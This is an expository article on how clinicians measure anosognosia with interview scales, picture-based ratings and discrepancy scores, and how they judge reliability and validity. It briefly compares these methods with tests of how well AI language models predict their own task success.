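# Measuring unawareness of one's own deficits: awareness scales and discrepancy scores in patients, and self-prediction tests for AI systems

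## What a measure of unawareness consists of

Anosognosia is absent or reduced awareness of one's own neurological or cognitive deficit. It occurs after strokes and brain injuries and in dementia, and the deficit may be paralysis, blindness, failing memory or trouble with language. The best-known form concerns hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe patients who say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs, and who sometimes claim to have moved the limb when it did not move.

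*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) reproduces a case report on one such patient, CR, a woman whose left side was paralysed. She never brought up the paralysis herself. When the examiners asked about her left arm, she always said it could move without difficulty. When they told her to move it, she tried, and "after a few seconds she appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

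The French neurologist Joseph Babinski, who named the condition, described two women with paralysed left sides to the Neurological Society of Paris on 11 June 1914. Azouvi and Peskine translate part of his account in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. One woman's intellect seemed largely intact, yet she never mentioned the paralysis, and when he asked her to move her left arm she stayed still and silent, as though he had spoken to somebody else. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, translate the other woman's words as "It is not as if I am paralyzed". Constantin von Monakow had already reported two people unaware of their own blindness in 1885, and Gabriel Anton had published detailed cases in the 1890s. Viader argues in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* that Babinski's contribution was to recognise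 the phenomenon as distinct and name it.

Babinski wrote cautiously that the patients do not know, or appear not to know, that they are paralysed. He also asked whether the ignorance was real or feigned. Viader finds no firm answer in the 1914 paper, while Langer and Bogousslavsky hold that Babinski ultimately favoured a genuine disorder. Measuring the condition requires the same caution, because an examiner has to infer what a patient knows from what the patient says.

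### Self-report, reference standard and scoring rule

To measure unawareness in a case like CR's, an examiner needs a self-report, a reference standard and a rule for converting the gap between them into a score. The self-report is what the person says about an ability. The reference standard is what the examiner compares it with, which may be the examiner's own judgement, a relative's rating or a test result.

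*'Moving' a paralysed hand* (Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with all of these parts. The researchers blindfolded participants and told them to draw lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left. Participants rated their own performance. Three patients with a paralysed left hand and anosognosia gave themselves 3, 4 and 4, close to the average of 4 among healthy volunteers, who had moved both hands. Five patients with the same paralysis but no anosognosia gave themselves 0. The examiner, who could see that the left hand lay still, also rated the performance. The score for unawareness was the difference between the two ratings. Any such score that compares a self-rating with a reference standard in this way is called a discrepancy score.

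Subtraction is only one possible rule. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* describes a questionnaire of 15 yes-or-no items. The researchers treat the answers of a relative or other informant as the truth and count how often the patient's answers differ.

Clinicians have built a great many instruments from these parts. De Ruijter, Schoonbrood and colleagues (2020), in *Anosognosia in dementia*, found 49 for dementia alone and sorted them into three families:

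- In an interview rating (10 instruments), an examiner questions the patient and grades the answers, as on the four-step scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986 for paralysis.
- In a patient-informant discrepancy (25 instruments), the patient and an informant, meaning a relative, caregiver or clinician who rates the patient's abilities, answer the same questions, and the score is the distance between their answers.
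- In a prediction-performance discrepancy (14 instruments), the patient estimates how well he or she will do on a test and then takes it, and the score is the distance between estimate and result.

Researchers can question an AI system in the same ways. They can ask a language model whether it is impaired, and *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models detect a loss of numerical precision that the experimenters introduced. They can compare a model's description of its own work with a description by a user or another model. They can also ask for a self-prediction, an estimate of whether the system will succeed at a given task, and then have it try the task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used this method, every model predicted that it would do better than it did. The score uses only the system's answer and the result, so researchers don't have to decide whether a machine is aware of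 anything.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same score when nothing about the patient has changed. *Protocol for a systematic review exploring the psychometric properties* reproduces a definition from COSMIN, a panel of specialists in health measurement. The definition covers repetition with different questions from the same instrument, at different times and by different raters. For some measures of anosognosia, different raters give similar scores. De Ruijter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between examiners, where 1 is the maximum, for the Clinical Insight Rating Scale, a short interview for people with dementia.

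Repeated measurements are harder to interpret because awareness itself fluctuates. Azouvi and Peskine describe patients who acknowledge their weakness while the examiner demonstrates it and deny it again a few minutes later, so two interviews on the same afternoon can give different results and both be accurate. Practice can also change the score without any change in awareness. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who hear the same questions repeatedly may learn which answers the examiner expects.

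A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliability does not guarantee this. Some patients play down their difficulties to make a good impression. A clinician can mistake that for anosognosia, as de Ruijter and colleagues point out, and two clinicians who make the same mistake will agree closely.

The most direct test of a measure's validity is to compare it with a gold standard, a measurement that specialists already accept as correct. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* calls this agreement criterion validity and reports its panel's consensus that no gold standard exists for health measures based on patients' own reports. The panel allowed one exception, which is that the full version of a questionnaire can serve as the gold standard for a shortened one. De Ruijter and colleagues say that anosognosia in dementia also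 lacks a gold standard, so the instruments for measuring it cannot be validated. They cite an agreement of 0.80 between a nine-item questionnaire and the 30-item original, but this comparison falls under the panel's exception. It suggests that the shorter questionnaire can replace the original, but does not show whether the original measures unawareness.

A reference standard for a patient's ability is easy to confuse with a gold standard for her awareness. When CR says that her arm moves, the examiner can check by looking at the arm, so the reference standard for her ability is about as good as it could be. But the examiner wants to measure her awareness, and nobody can do that independently of what she says and does. In dementia, the reference standard for ability is often unreliable as well. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's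 Disease*, note that comparing a patient with an informant's report assumes the informant is accurate, although anxiety, depression or the burden of caring may distort what a relative reports.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They predict what should follow if a measure works, including how strongly and in which direction it should correlate with other things, and then test those predictions. The COSMIN term for this is construct validity. The drawing experiment illustrates it, although Garbarini and colleagues designed the experiment to find out whether anosognosic patients still plan movements of the paralysed hand. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become oval. If the anosognosic patients' high self-ratings reflect a real experience of moving the left hand, the lines they draw with the right hand should show the same distortion,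 and those drawn by patients who know they are paralysed should not. The researchers found this pattern. Three patients is a small sample, but the result counts against the suspicion that such patients give high ratings without experiencing any movement.

The lack of an agreed standard also makes it uncertain how common the condition is. Beccherle and colleagues put the rate of anosognosia for hemiplegia after damage to the right half of the brain at 15% to 54.1%, depending on the method of assessment. Timing must explain part of that range, since in one study that Azouvi and Peskine tabulate, the rate fell from 32% three days after the stroke to 18% after a week and 5% after six months. The methods may also measure different things. According to *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*, examiners' ratings usually reflect general unawareness,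 while questionnaires and tests concern particular abilities.

### Ten tasks and ten predictions

Researchers can often check easily whether an AI system has succeeded at a task, and they can ask it for a prediction on each of hundreds of tasks. This lets them split "knowing what one can do" into several quantities, defined here using an invented example. Suppose an examiner gives a language model ten programming tasks and, before each attempt, asks for the probability that it will succeed. It succeeds at five. The "original" column of the table shows its predictions, and the other columns show predictions it might have given instead for the same tasks, with the same results.

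| Task | Result | Original | Scattered | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | success | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | success | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | success | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | failure | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | success | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 7 | failure | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 8 | failure | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 9 | failure | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | failure | 70% | 30% | 40% |
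| **Mean prediction** | | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compute overconfidence as the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. The original predictions average (5 × 90 + 5 × 70) / 10 = 80%, and the model succeeds at 50% of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 30 percentage points. Cacciamani and colleagues quote an equivalent formula for patients' memory tests: estimated score minus actual score, divided by the maximum score, times 100. A patient who expects to recall eight words out of ten but recalls five also scores 30.

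Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. In the original column, four of the five tasks given a 90% chance of success succeed (80%), but only one of the five given a 70% chance does (20%). In groups this small, a shortfall can easily be due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% five times will see at least one failure about 41% of the time, so the shortfall at 90% means little. The same forecaster, saying 70% five times, would see one success or none only about 3% of the time.

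Discrimination is how well the predictions separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. In the original column, the success has the higher prediction in 16 pairs, the failure does in one (task 6 against task 5), and the other 8 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 8/2) / 25 = 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

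The scattered predictions average 50%, which equals the success rate, so their overconfidence is zero. However, they don't separate successes from failures. Among the 25 pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher prediction in 6, the lower one in 6, and the same one in 13, so the AUROC is (6 + 13/2) / 25 = 0.50. The predictions are also not calibrated, since half of the tasks at 80% succeed and so do half of the tasks at 30%. The errors in the two groups cancel in the mean. A model that predicted 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these ten tasks, but its AUROC would still be 0.5 because all 25 pairs would tie.

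Lowering every prediction by 30 points removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.80, because the predictions stay in the same order.

The difference between these faults matters in practice. In one of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues let models accept or decline tasks that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a model should accept any task it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of solving. With the original predictions, it would accept all ten tasks and break even. With the lowered ones, it would accept tasks 1 to 5 and earn three dollars. With the scattered ones, it would accept tasks 2, 4, 7 and 9 and break even, and raising or lowering all its predictions by the same amount would not help. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested mostly resembled the original column. All were overconfident, but most could still tell, better than chance, which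 tasks they would solve.

The examiner cannot compute an AUROC for the patient who expected to recall eight words, because the patient gave only one estimate for the whole test. That estimate shows the gap between expected and actual recall, but an AUROC requires separate predictions that can be ranked. To learn whether the patient can tell the easy items from the hard ones, the examiner would have to ask about each item separately and record each result.

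## Interview scales for unawareness of paralysis

Clinicians usually measure unawareness of paralysis with a structured interview scale, a fixed series of questions whose answers an examiner converts into a grade. According to Beccherle and colleagues, Cutting was the first to attach a scoring system to such an interview, in 1978. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, by Aimola Davies, White and Davies, compares the questions in nine published interviews. Cutting's interview shared five questions with one from 1952. Two were about why the patient was in hospital, and three were about the limbs, such as whether an arm or leg was weak, paralysed or numb. If a patient denied any weakness, the examiner had them raise both arms and pointed out that one was lower. Cutting assessed 70 patients within eight days of their stroke. He found anosognosia in 28 of the 48 with damage to the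 right half of the brain (58%) and in 3 of the 22 with damage to the left (14%).

Cutting also asked whether the arm felt strange, whether it belonged to somebody else and whether the patient ever felt a third arm, and he called such beliefs "anosognosic phenomena". Karnath and Baier report in *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia* that 29% of his patients with left-sided paralysis had these phenomena without denying the paralysis.

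### The four grades of the Bisiach scale

In 1986, Bisiach and colleagues built on Cutting's interview with a scale graded by how much prompting a patient needs before acknowledging the paralysis.

| Grade | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In answer to a general question about complaints | no anosognosia |
| 1 | Only in answer to a specific question about the strength of the limb | mild |
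| 2 | Only after the examiner has demonstrated it | moderate |
| 3 | Never | severe |

The examiner can demonstrate the paralysis with the ordinary strength test. The patient lies on her back and tries to hold her arm up at 45 degrees for 30 seconds. A severely paralysed arm drops to the bed within five seconds.

A hypothetical patient cannot move her left arm at all. The examiner asks what is troubling her, and she mentions a headache and a bad night's sleep, which rules out grade 0. The examiner then asks whether her left arm has lost any strength. She answers that it is fine, which rules out grade 1. Next the examiner lifts the arm, tells her to keep it there and lets go, and it falls onto the bed. If she now says that the arm is weak, she receives grade 2. She has shown emergent awareness, meaning that she noticed the difficulty only while attempting the task. If she insists that nothing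 is wrong with the arm, she receives grade 3.

Patients' answers are often ambiguous. Karnath and Baier mention patients who explained a failed movement by saying that the leg was tired or the arm lazy. One examiner might take this as an excuse and another as a grudging admission of weakness. The rating also depends on how many times the examiner demonstrates the weakness. Willanger and colleagues, who used a similar scheme in 1981, reserved their most severe category for patients who still denied the weakness after at least three demonstrations. Of their 55 patients, 14 fell into this category. Another 11 admitted some difficulty after trying to move, but the admission usually did not last. An examiner who stopped after one demonstration might have put more patients in the severe group.

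Partial weakness causes a different problem, because a patient who can still move the arm a little is right to say that it moves. Some researchers therefore study only complete paralysis. Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), included patients with milder weakness and asked anyone who said only that the arm could move whether it could move as usual. Patients who said that movement was harder than usual received grade 1. Those who said yes went on to the demonstration and received grade 2 or 3, depending on how they reacted to it.

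### The dispute over grade 1

A patient who is fully aware that her arm is paralysed can still receive grade 1, because the opening question is about complaints in general and she may answer with whatever bothers her most. Beccherle and colleagues give pain as an example.

Baier and Karnath looked for such cases in 2005 among 128 people with a recent stroke and a weak or paralysed limb. Seventeen received grade 1. Sixteen of them had answered the general question by naming another effect of the stroke, and they acknowledged the weakness as soon as the examiner asked about it. Baier and Karnath concluded that this was reasonable and that only grades 2 and 3 should count as anosognosia. Willanger and colleagues had used the same cutoff in 1981, and so had Bisiach and colleagues, although they called grade 1 "mild anosognosia".

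The general question can also miss patients who are unaware of their paralysis. Azouvi and Peskine report that one of Babinski's patients complained of an old phlebitis, an inflamed vein, but did not know that half her body was paralysed. Her answer to the general question would have sounded much like those of Baier and Karnath's sixteen patients. Only the direct question about the limb could have distinguished her from them, which is a good reason to base the diagnosis on that question. Grade 1 may also include patients who know about the paralysis but don't much care about it, an indifference that Babinski named anosodiaphoria. The scale does not separate them from patients who are preoccupied with pain.

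Other patients admit that something is wrong with the arm but blame the wrong cause, such as an old operation or arthrosis (wear of the joints). In *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, Moro, Besharati and colleagues give these patients a score of 1.5 and count anyone scoring 1.5 or higher as anosognosic. A patient who says that she could lift her arm if it didn't hurt would, by the same reasoning, score 1.5 and count as anosognosic. A patient who first complains of pain but, when asked, says that her arm is paralysed scores 1 and does not.

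The choice of cut-off strongly affects how common the condition appears. Aimola Davies and colleagues list three studies that applied both cut-offs to the same patients. Starkstein and colleagues (1992) and Appelros and colleagues (2002) used a related questionnaire, and Baier and Karnath used the Bisiach scale.

| Study | Patients assessed | Time since stroke | Mild, moderate or severe | Moderate or severe only |
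|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starkstein | 80 | about 1 week | 27 (34%) | 19 (24%) |
| Appelros | 276 | 1–4 days | 48 (17%) | 33 (12%) |
| Baier and Karnath | 128 | up to 15 days | 29 (23%) | 12 (9%) |

Leaving out the mild cases removes about 30% of the diagnoses in the first two studies and 59% in the third. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, give published rates of 13% to 58% after damage to the right half of the brain, and 10% to about 32% under the stricter rule. Those two ranges come from partly different studies, so the table is better evidence of the cut-off's own effect. Using the same cut-off does not make the studies agree, since the strict rates in the table still differ by a factor of two and a half.

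Researchers who want to compare clear cases can avoid the dispute by leaving out grade 1. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 95 patients with grades 2 or 3 and 79 patients with grade 0. This separates the groups clearly, but the proportion of anosognosic patients in such a sample can't be used to estimate how common the condition is.

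### Requests to move and questions about the result

In many interviews, examiners ask whether the patient can move the arm, but they do not always ask the patient to try. Berti and colleagues included this request in their 1996 interview. If a patient denies that his left arm is impaired, the examiner tells him to touch the examiner's hand with it, then asks whether he did. If he says yes, the examiner asks whether he is sure and says that it is strange, because no touch was visible.

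*The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how examiners score this interview. A patient who acknowledges the paralysis scores 0. One who denies it but admits that he did not reach the hand scores 1, and one who denies both the paralysis and failing to reach the hand scores 2. Scores of 1 and 2 both count as anosognosia.

The middle score in Berti's interview, 1, requires less awareness than grade 2 on the Bisiach scale. A patient receives 1 for admitting a single failure while still denying the impairment behind it, but receives a Bisiach grade of 2 only for accepting, after the demonstration, that the limb is impaired. Someone who says "No, I didn't touch it, I'm too tired" would therefore receive 1 in Berti's interview but probably 3 on the Bisiach scale. A score of 2 in Berti's interview is given only to patients who report a movement that never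 happened, whereas a Bisiach grade of 3 also includes patients who saw the arm stay still and explained it away.

Berti and colleagues also asked patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could carry out various actions. People can acknowledge a paralysis and still misjudge what it prevents them from doing. Aimola Davies and colleagues retell the case of an 89-year-old woman whom House and Hodges examined six months after a stroke. She said her left arm was weak and, after a demonstration, rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten. She used a wheelchair but insisted she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her. She would not count as anosognosic on the Bisiach scale, because she acknowledged the weakness without needing a demonstration.

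Questions about everyday actions can also make an aware patient look unaware. Aimola Davies and colleagues asked a man with a completely paralysed right side whether he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. He said yes, which sounded like an overestimate because they had classed the task as two-handed. He then tied the knot with his left hand alone. Aimola Davies and colleagues recommend asking patients to perform, or at least describe, any two-handed action they say they can do. Marcel and colleagues collected ratings both before and after the attempt.

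Feinberg and colleagues (2000) replaced the short grading scale with ten items. The examiner scores each item 0 for full awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness or 1 for complete unawareness, then adds up the scores. In one item, the examiner mentions that the doctors have found some paralysis and asks whether the patient agrees. In another, the patient lifts the left arm with the right hand and says whether it feels weak. The examiner also lifts the left arm and lets it drop, first on the patient's left side and then on the right. Many of these patients have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space, so they are more likely to see the arm fall on the right.

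A total out of ten can record smaller differences than a four-grade scale, but it doesn't show the pattern of answers. A patient who is half aware on every item scores 5, as does one who firmly denies five things and freely admits the other five. The Bisiach grade is cruder, but it shows what the patient had to see or hear before acknowledging the paralysis.

### The Motor Unawareness Assessment

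Moro and colleagues published a much longer interview in 2021, the Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA). It has 40 items, many taken from earlier interviews, and takes 10 to 20 minutes. The examiner asks about the patient's limbs, about eating, dressing and getting about, and whether the patient expects to walk next week. The examiner also asks whether the arm feels as if it moves by itself or belongs to someone else, and about emotions such as hatred of the arm.

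In three items that need no spoken answer, the examiner asks the patient to lift a tray of glasses, open a book at a set page and put a glove on the left hand. A patient who takes the tray by the middle with one hand acts as though she knows the left hand will not help, whereas one who grips a single end acts as though the left hand were holding the other. Moro and colleagues call what these tasks measure implicit awareness, and what patients say in words explicit awareness.

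The researchers recruited 131 patients with damage to the right side of the brain from four hospital wards in the United Kingdom and a rehabilitation clinic in Italy. They excluded 29 because too many answers were missing and two because they had delusions about whose limb it was. Of the remaining 100, 48 were anosognosic. A principal component analysis, which groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together, produced five factors. For each factor, the researchers added up the scores of its items, each from 0 to 2, and looked for a cut-off.

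They chose the cut-offs by receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which gives the sensitivity and specificity of every possible cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of anosognosic patients who score at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of other patients who score below it. A lower cut-off catches more anosognosic patients but mislabels more of the others, so the researchers chose a compromise. The AUROC in the table shows how well each score separates the two groups across all cut-offs, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

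| Score | Cut-off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit awareness | 11 | 0.96 |
| Implicit awareness | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Sense of owning the limb | 3 | below 0.54 |
| Sense of agency and illusory movement | 2 | below 0.54 |
| Emotional reactions | 6 | below 0.54 |
| All scored items | 27 | 0.92 |
| Explicit and implicit awareness together | 13 | 0.98 |

Three of the five factors do not separate the groups. For example, 42% of the anosognosic patients and 38% of the others passed the cut-off for feeling that the limb was not their own. Adding the items from these factors to the total makes it worse at identifying anosognosia, so Moro and colleagues recommend the combined explicit and implicit score for diagnosis. By contrast, Baier and Karnath found in 2008 that, of 79 patients, all but one of those who denied their paralysis also had a disturbed sense of owning the limb, and nobody else did. Moro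 and colleagues had excluded two aware patients with delusions about owning the limb, so the exclusions cannot explain the high rate of disturbances in their aware group.

The AUROC of 0.98 shows that the new interview agrees closely with two older ones, the Bisiach scale and Berti's interview, which are also the source of some of its questions. The researchers counted a patient as anosognosic if either of the older interviews indicated it. They also chose the cut-offs using the same 100 patients, so the cut-offs might fit a new group less well.

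Among the 52 patients whom the old interviews classed as aware, 15 scored above the MUNA cut-off for explicit or implicit unawareness. Moro and colleagues take this as a sign that the MUNA is more sensitive, but it could equally mean that the test gives false alarms, and there is no gold standard to settle the question. Eleven of the 15 scored above only the implicit cut-off, which is very low at 0.75. The examiner gives one point for hesitating before doing a task correctly with one hand, so a patient who hesitates over the tray and does everything else perfectly is above the cut-off. Some of the eleven may have acted as if both hands worked, and others may just have been slow.

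The evidence on reliability is incomplete. The items on explicit and implicit awareness are very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha is 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). Two examiners scored the written answers and settled disagreements with a third, but Moro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement between raters or the stability of scores over time.

### Fluctuation, learning and recovery

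Stability over time would be hard to test because awareness fluctuates. Vocat and colleagues allowed for this by using two scales in each examination, with the Bisiach questions first and a version of Feinberg's items at the end. Moro and colleagues' rule, under which denial in either of two interviews is enough for a diagnosis, also makes it less likely that a patient is missed because she was aware of her paralysis during one interview. But it raises the reported frequency. Suppose a patient denies her paralysis half the time. One interview has a 50% chance of detecting this, and two have a 75% chance if her state at the second does not depend on her state at the first.

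Patients may learn the expected answers from earlier interviews, doctors or relatives and repeat them without believing them. The Bisiach scale is particularly prone to this problem because a patient who mentions the paralysis at the first question receives grade 0, and the examiner has no reason to go on to the demonstration. Levine and colleagues argued in 1991 that, for this reason, opening questions about the illness reveal little. Moro and colleagues followed their advice. They still ask why the patient is in hospital but do not score the answer.

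Learning also complicates the evidence on recovery. Vocat and colleagues tested the same 58 patients repeatedly and found that the rate of anosognosia fell from 32% to 5% within six months. The fall does not come from comparing different groups of patients, but it might partly come from practice with the interview. At three days, anosognosia was most strongly associated with a loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At one week it was more associated with spatial neglect and disorientation, and the patients in whom it persisted tended to have additional damage in several regions, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Such patients might be slower to discover that they are paralysed, or slower to remember what they have been told to say. An interview alone cannot separate these explanations. A task like lifting the tray could help, since a patient who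 has only learned the right words may still reach for it as if she had two working hands.

### Patients who cannot answer the questions

An interview requires a patient who can understand questions and reply. Damage to the left half of the brain often causes aphasia, a loss of language, and researchers commonly exclude patients who have it. Moro and colleagues recruited only people with damage to the right half, as did Vocat and colleagues. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* notes that these exclusions make it difficult to establish whether anosognosia is more common after right-sided damage, as Babinski suspected.

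Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Cocchini and colleagues (2009) in which 22 of 42 patients with left-sided damage could not complete a structured interview. The interview identified two of the other 20 (10%) as anosognosic. The true rate among all 42 could have been anywhere from 5% (2 patients), if none of the excluded patients was anosognosic, to 57% (24 patients), if all of them were. Using a picture-based test, the VATA-m, the researchers were able to assess 30 of the patients and found a much higher rate than with the interview.

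Across the 25 studies in Simioni and colleagues' review, rates of unawareness after left-sided damage range from 3.6% to 50%. The lowest rate (two of 56 patients) and the highest (four of eight) are both based on few cases.

Doctors preparing epilepsy patients for surgery sometimes put one half of the brain to sleep for a few minutes with a barbiturate, which briefly paralyses the opposite side of the body. Patients can answer questions once language has returned. Azouvi and Peskine report that Adair and colleagues questioned 31 patients both during the paralysis and afterwards. Thirty denied the weakness after an injection on the right, and 15 after one on the left. These patients had minutes to discover the paralysis, whereas stroke patients have days, so the percentages do not apply to stroke. But the difference between the two sides suggests that Babinski's suspicion was partly right,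 and the 15 denials after left-sided injections suggest that interviews miss many cases among patients with aphasia.

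## Picture-based ratings of everyday actions

The Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-m) requires little more than looking at a drawing and pointing to a number, which some patients can do even if they cannot manage an interview. Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues (2009), in *Vata-m*, began with 17 drawings of simple actions and showed them to five healthy volunteers. They changed any drawing that fewer than four of the five could name. Five other volunteers and three patients with aphasia then recognised every picture.

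Twelve of the pictures in the finished test count towards the score. Eight show actions that normally need two hands, such as opening a bottle, washing dishes or dealing cards, and four show actions that need both feet, such as climbing stairs or riding a bicycle. The examiner asks whether the patient has any difficulty with each action. The patient answers by saying or pointing to a number on a scale from 0 (no difficulty) to 3 (major difficulty, or impossible), with a smiling face at one end and an unsmiling one at the other. The examiner puts each sheet on the side of the patient's good arm, because patients with spatial neglect may overlook the other side.

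An informant answers the same questions about the patient, and the examiner subtracts the patient's total from the informant's. A positive result means the patient rates her abilities higher than the informant does. If a relative and a staff member both rate the patient, the examiner averages their ratings first.

A hypothetical patient has a paralysed left arm. Her husband gives six of the eight two-handed actions a 3 and the other two a 2, for a total of 22 out of 24. A nurse gives three actions a 3 and five a 2, for a total of 19. The average of these two totals is 20.5. The patient gives three actions a 2, three a 1 and two a 0, for a total of 9. Her discrepancy score for the upper limb is 20.5 − 9 = 11.5, on a scale from −24 to +24.

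This method works better than an interview for patients with partial weakness. If a man's arm is weak but usable, his informant's ratings will be low too, so he appears unaware only if his own ratings are clearly lower. However, the score can't exceed the informant's total. If the informant gives him 6 points out of 24, he can't score above 6, even if he believes his arm is perfect.

### Where unawareness begins

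Two people who know a patient well also disagree about what she can do, so a small discrepancy is not evidence of anosognosia. Della Sala and colleagues had two informants for 36 of their patients, a relative or friend and a professional. The informants' totals for the two-handed actions differed by 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The researchers set the cut-off two standard deviations above that average, at 3.8 points. They set the boundaries between mild, moderate and severe unawareness differently, at average gaps of one and two points per action.

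| Score | Mean disagreement between informants (SD) | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limb (maximum 24) | 1.4 (1.2) | 3.8–8 | 8.1–16 | 16.1–24 |
| Lower limb (maximum 12) | 0.7 (1.4) | 3.5–4 | 4.1–8 | 8.1–12 |
| Whole test (maximum 36) | 1.9 (2.2) | 6.3–12 | 12.1–24 | 24.1–36 |

The invented patient's 11.5 therefore counts as moderate.

Later papers differ on the lower limit for the arm. *Is This Within Reach?*, a study of how patients judge which actions are possible for them, sets it at any score above 3. The original arithmetic gives 3.8, and Beccherle and colleagues' review gives the same figure. The difference has almost no practical effect because scores are whole numbers with one informant and can include half points with two, so the two limits would class only a score of 3.5 differently.

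The cut-offs are best treated as approximate. For the legs, the two ways of setting limits leave a mild band that contains only scores of 3.5 and 4. The choice of two standard deviations also assumes that disagreements between informants follow a normal distribution, in which about 98% of pairs would fall below the cut-off. They can't follow one closely, because disagreements are never negative, and a normal distribution with the whole test's mean of 1.9 and standard deviation of 2.2 would put about a fifth of pairs below zero. The sample of 36 pairs is also too small to show precisely how often two well-informed people would differ by more than the whole test's cut-off of 6.3 points.

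The informants' accuracy also matters. Informants' ratings of difficulty for 54 patients correlated at −0.47 with a physiotherapist's measurements of the patients' limb strength. Della Sala and colleagues take this as support for the ratings, although limb strength accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in them. Strength is only one of the things that affect whether someone can wash dishes, so a perfect match would be surprising. But Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2012), in *Assessing Anosognosia*, acknowledge that informants' judgements are subjective and suggest that comparison with actual performance may be preferable.

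Researchers have since used the picture format for other deficits. In *VATA-ADL*, Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues list versions for language, memory and tool use, and add one for activities of daily living. Reverberi, Beschin and colleagues extend the format to swallowing in *The Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for Dysphagia*. In the tool-use version, an examiner, rather than a relative, rates the patient's ability. Buchmann, Jung and colleagues (2018), who designed it, argue in *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* that relatives may be too emotionally involved and may not know what the patient can currently do. Their examiner watched patients use tools such as a spatula before rating them, but saw them attempt only about 30% of the pictured actions and had to estimate the ratings for the rest.

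Patients, too, often have to estimate their ability to do things they haven't tried recently. Someone in hospital since a stroke has probably tried to wash his hands but not the dishes. In the 2009 study, the two-handed actions that best identified unaware patients were opening a bottle, washing dishes and dealing cards. Clapping and walking, which are common topics in interviews, did relatively poorly. The designers suspect that patients have heard the common questions so often that they have learned the answers. Another possible explanation is that patients overrate themselves on the dishes because they haven't yet tried and failed. In a later paper on daily living, however, the designers argue that an aware patient with a paralysed side can know that driving would be hard without trying it, so the questions in that paper ask whether the patient *would* have difficulty.

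### Check items

A patient who answers 0 to every question gets the highest possible discrepancy score. He may be unaware of his paralysis, but he may also have misunderstood the task, or be repeating one answer because of his brain damage, a symptom called perseveration. The VATA-m includes four check items to catch such patients. These are actions whose difficulty is obvious whether or not a person is paralysed:

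- Two are easy, such as drinking from a glass, and the patient should answer 0 or 1.
- Two are practically impossible, such as jumping over a lorry or juggling five balls, and the patient should answer 2 or 3.

The check items do not count towards the score, but one wrong answer excludes the patient. No rating is acceptable for both kinds of check item, so anyone who gives the same answer throughout will fail. Someone who answers at random has a 1-in-2 chance of passing each item and a 1-in-16 chance of passing all four. In the original study, five of the 68 patients and one of the 100 informants failed.

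Using both kinds of item is important. Buchmann and colleagues kept only the lorry item, and 7 of their 58 patients failed it. But a patient who answered 3 to every question would have passed, and so would half of those answering at random.

People without brain damage can fail check items too. In the study of daily living, 6 of 90 stroke patients failed at least one, as did 6 of 61 healthy older people, who had filled in the test at home with no examiner to explain it. Some check items don't suit everyone. The designers advise ignoring the question about hearing a loudspeaker if the person is deaf, and the one about swinging on a trapeze if the person used to be an acrobat.

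These items are the main clinical safeguard against response style, a habit of using the scale in a way unrelated to the question, but they detect only extreme forms of it. Suppose a patient understands every question but habitually answers one point too low. He rates the glass 0 and the lorry 2, and passes. On the eight two-handed actions, the same habit can add up to 8 points to his discrepancy score, enough to class a fully aware patient as mildly anosognosic. The check items also can't expose a patient who wants to make a good impression, since he can admit that he can't juggle and still deny any trouble with the dishes.

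### Patients with damage to the left half of the brain

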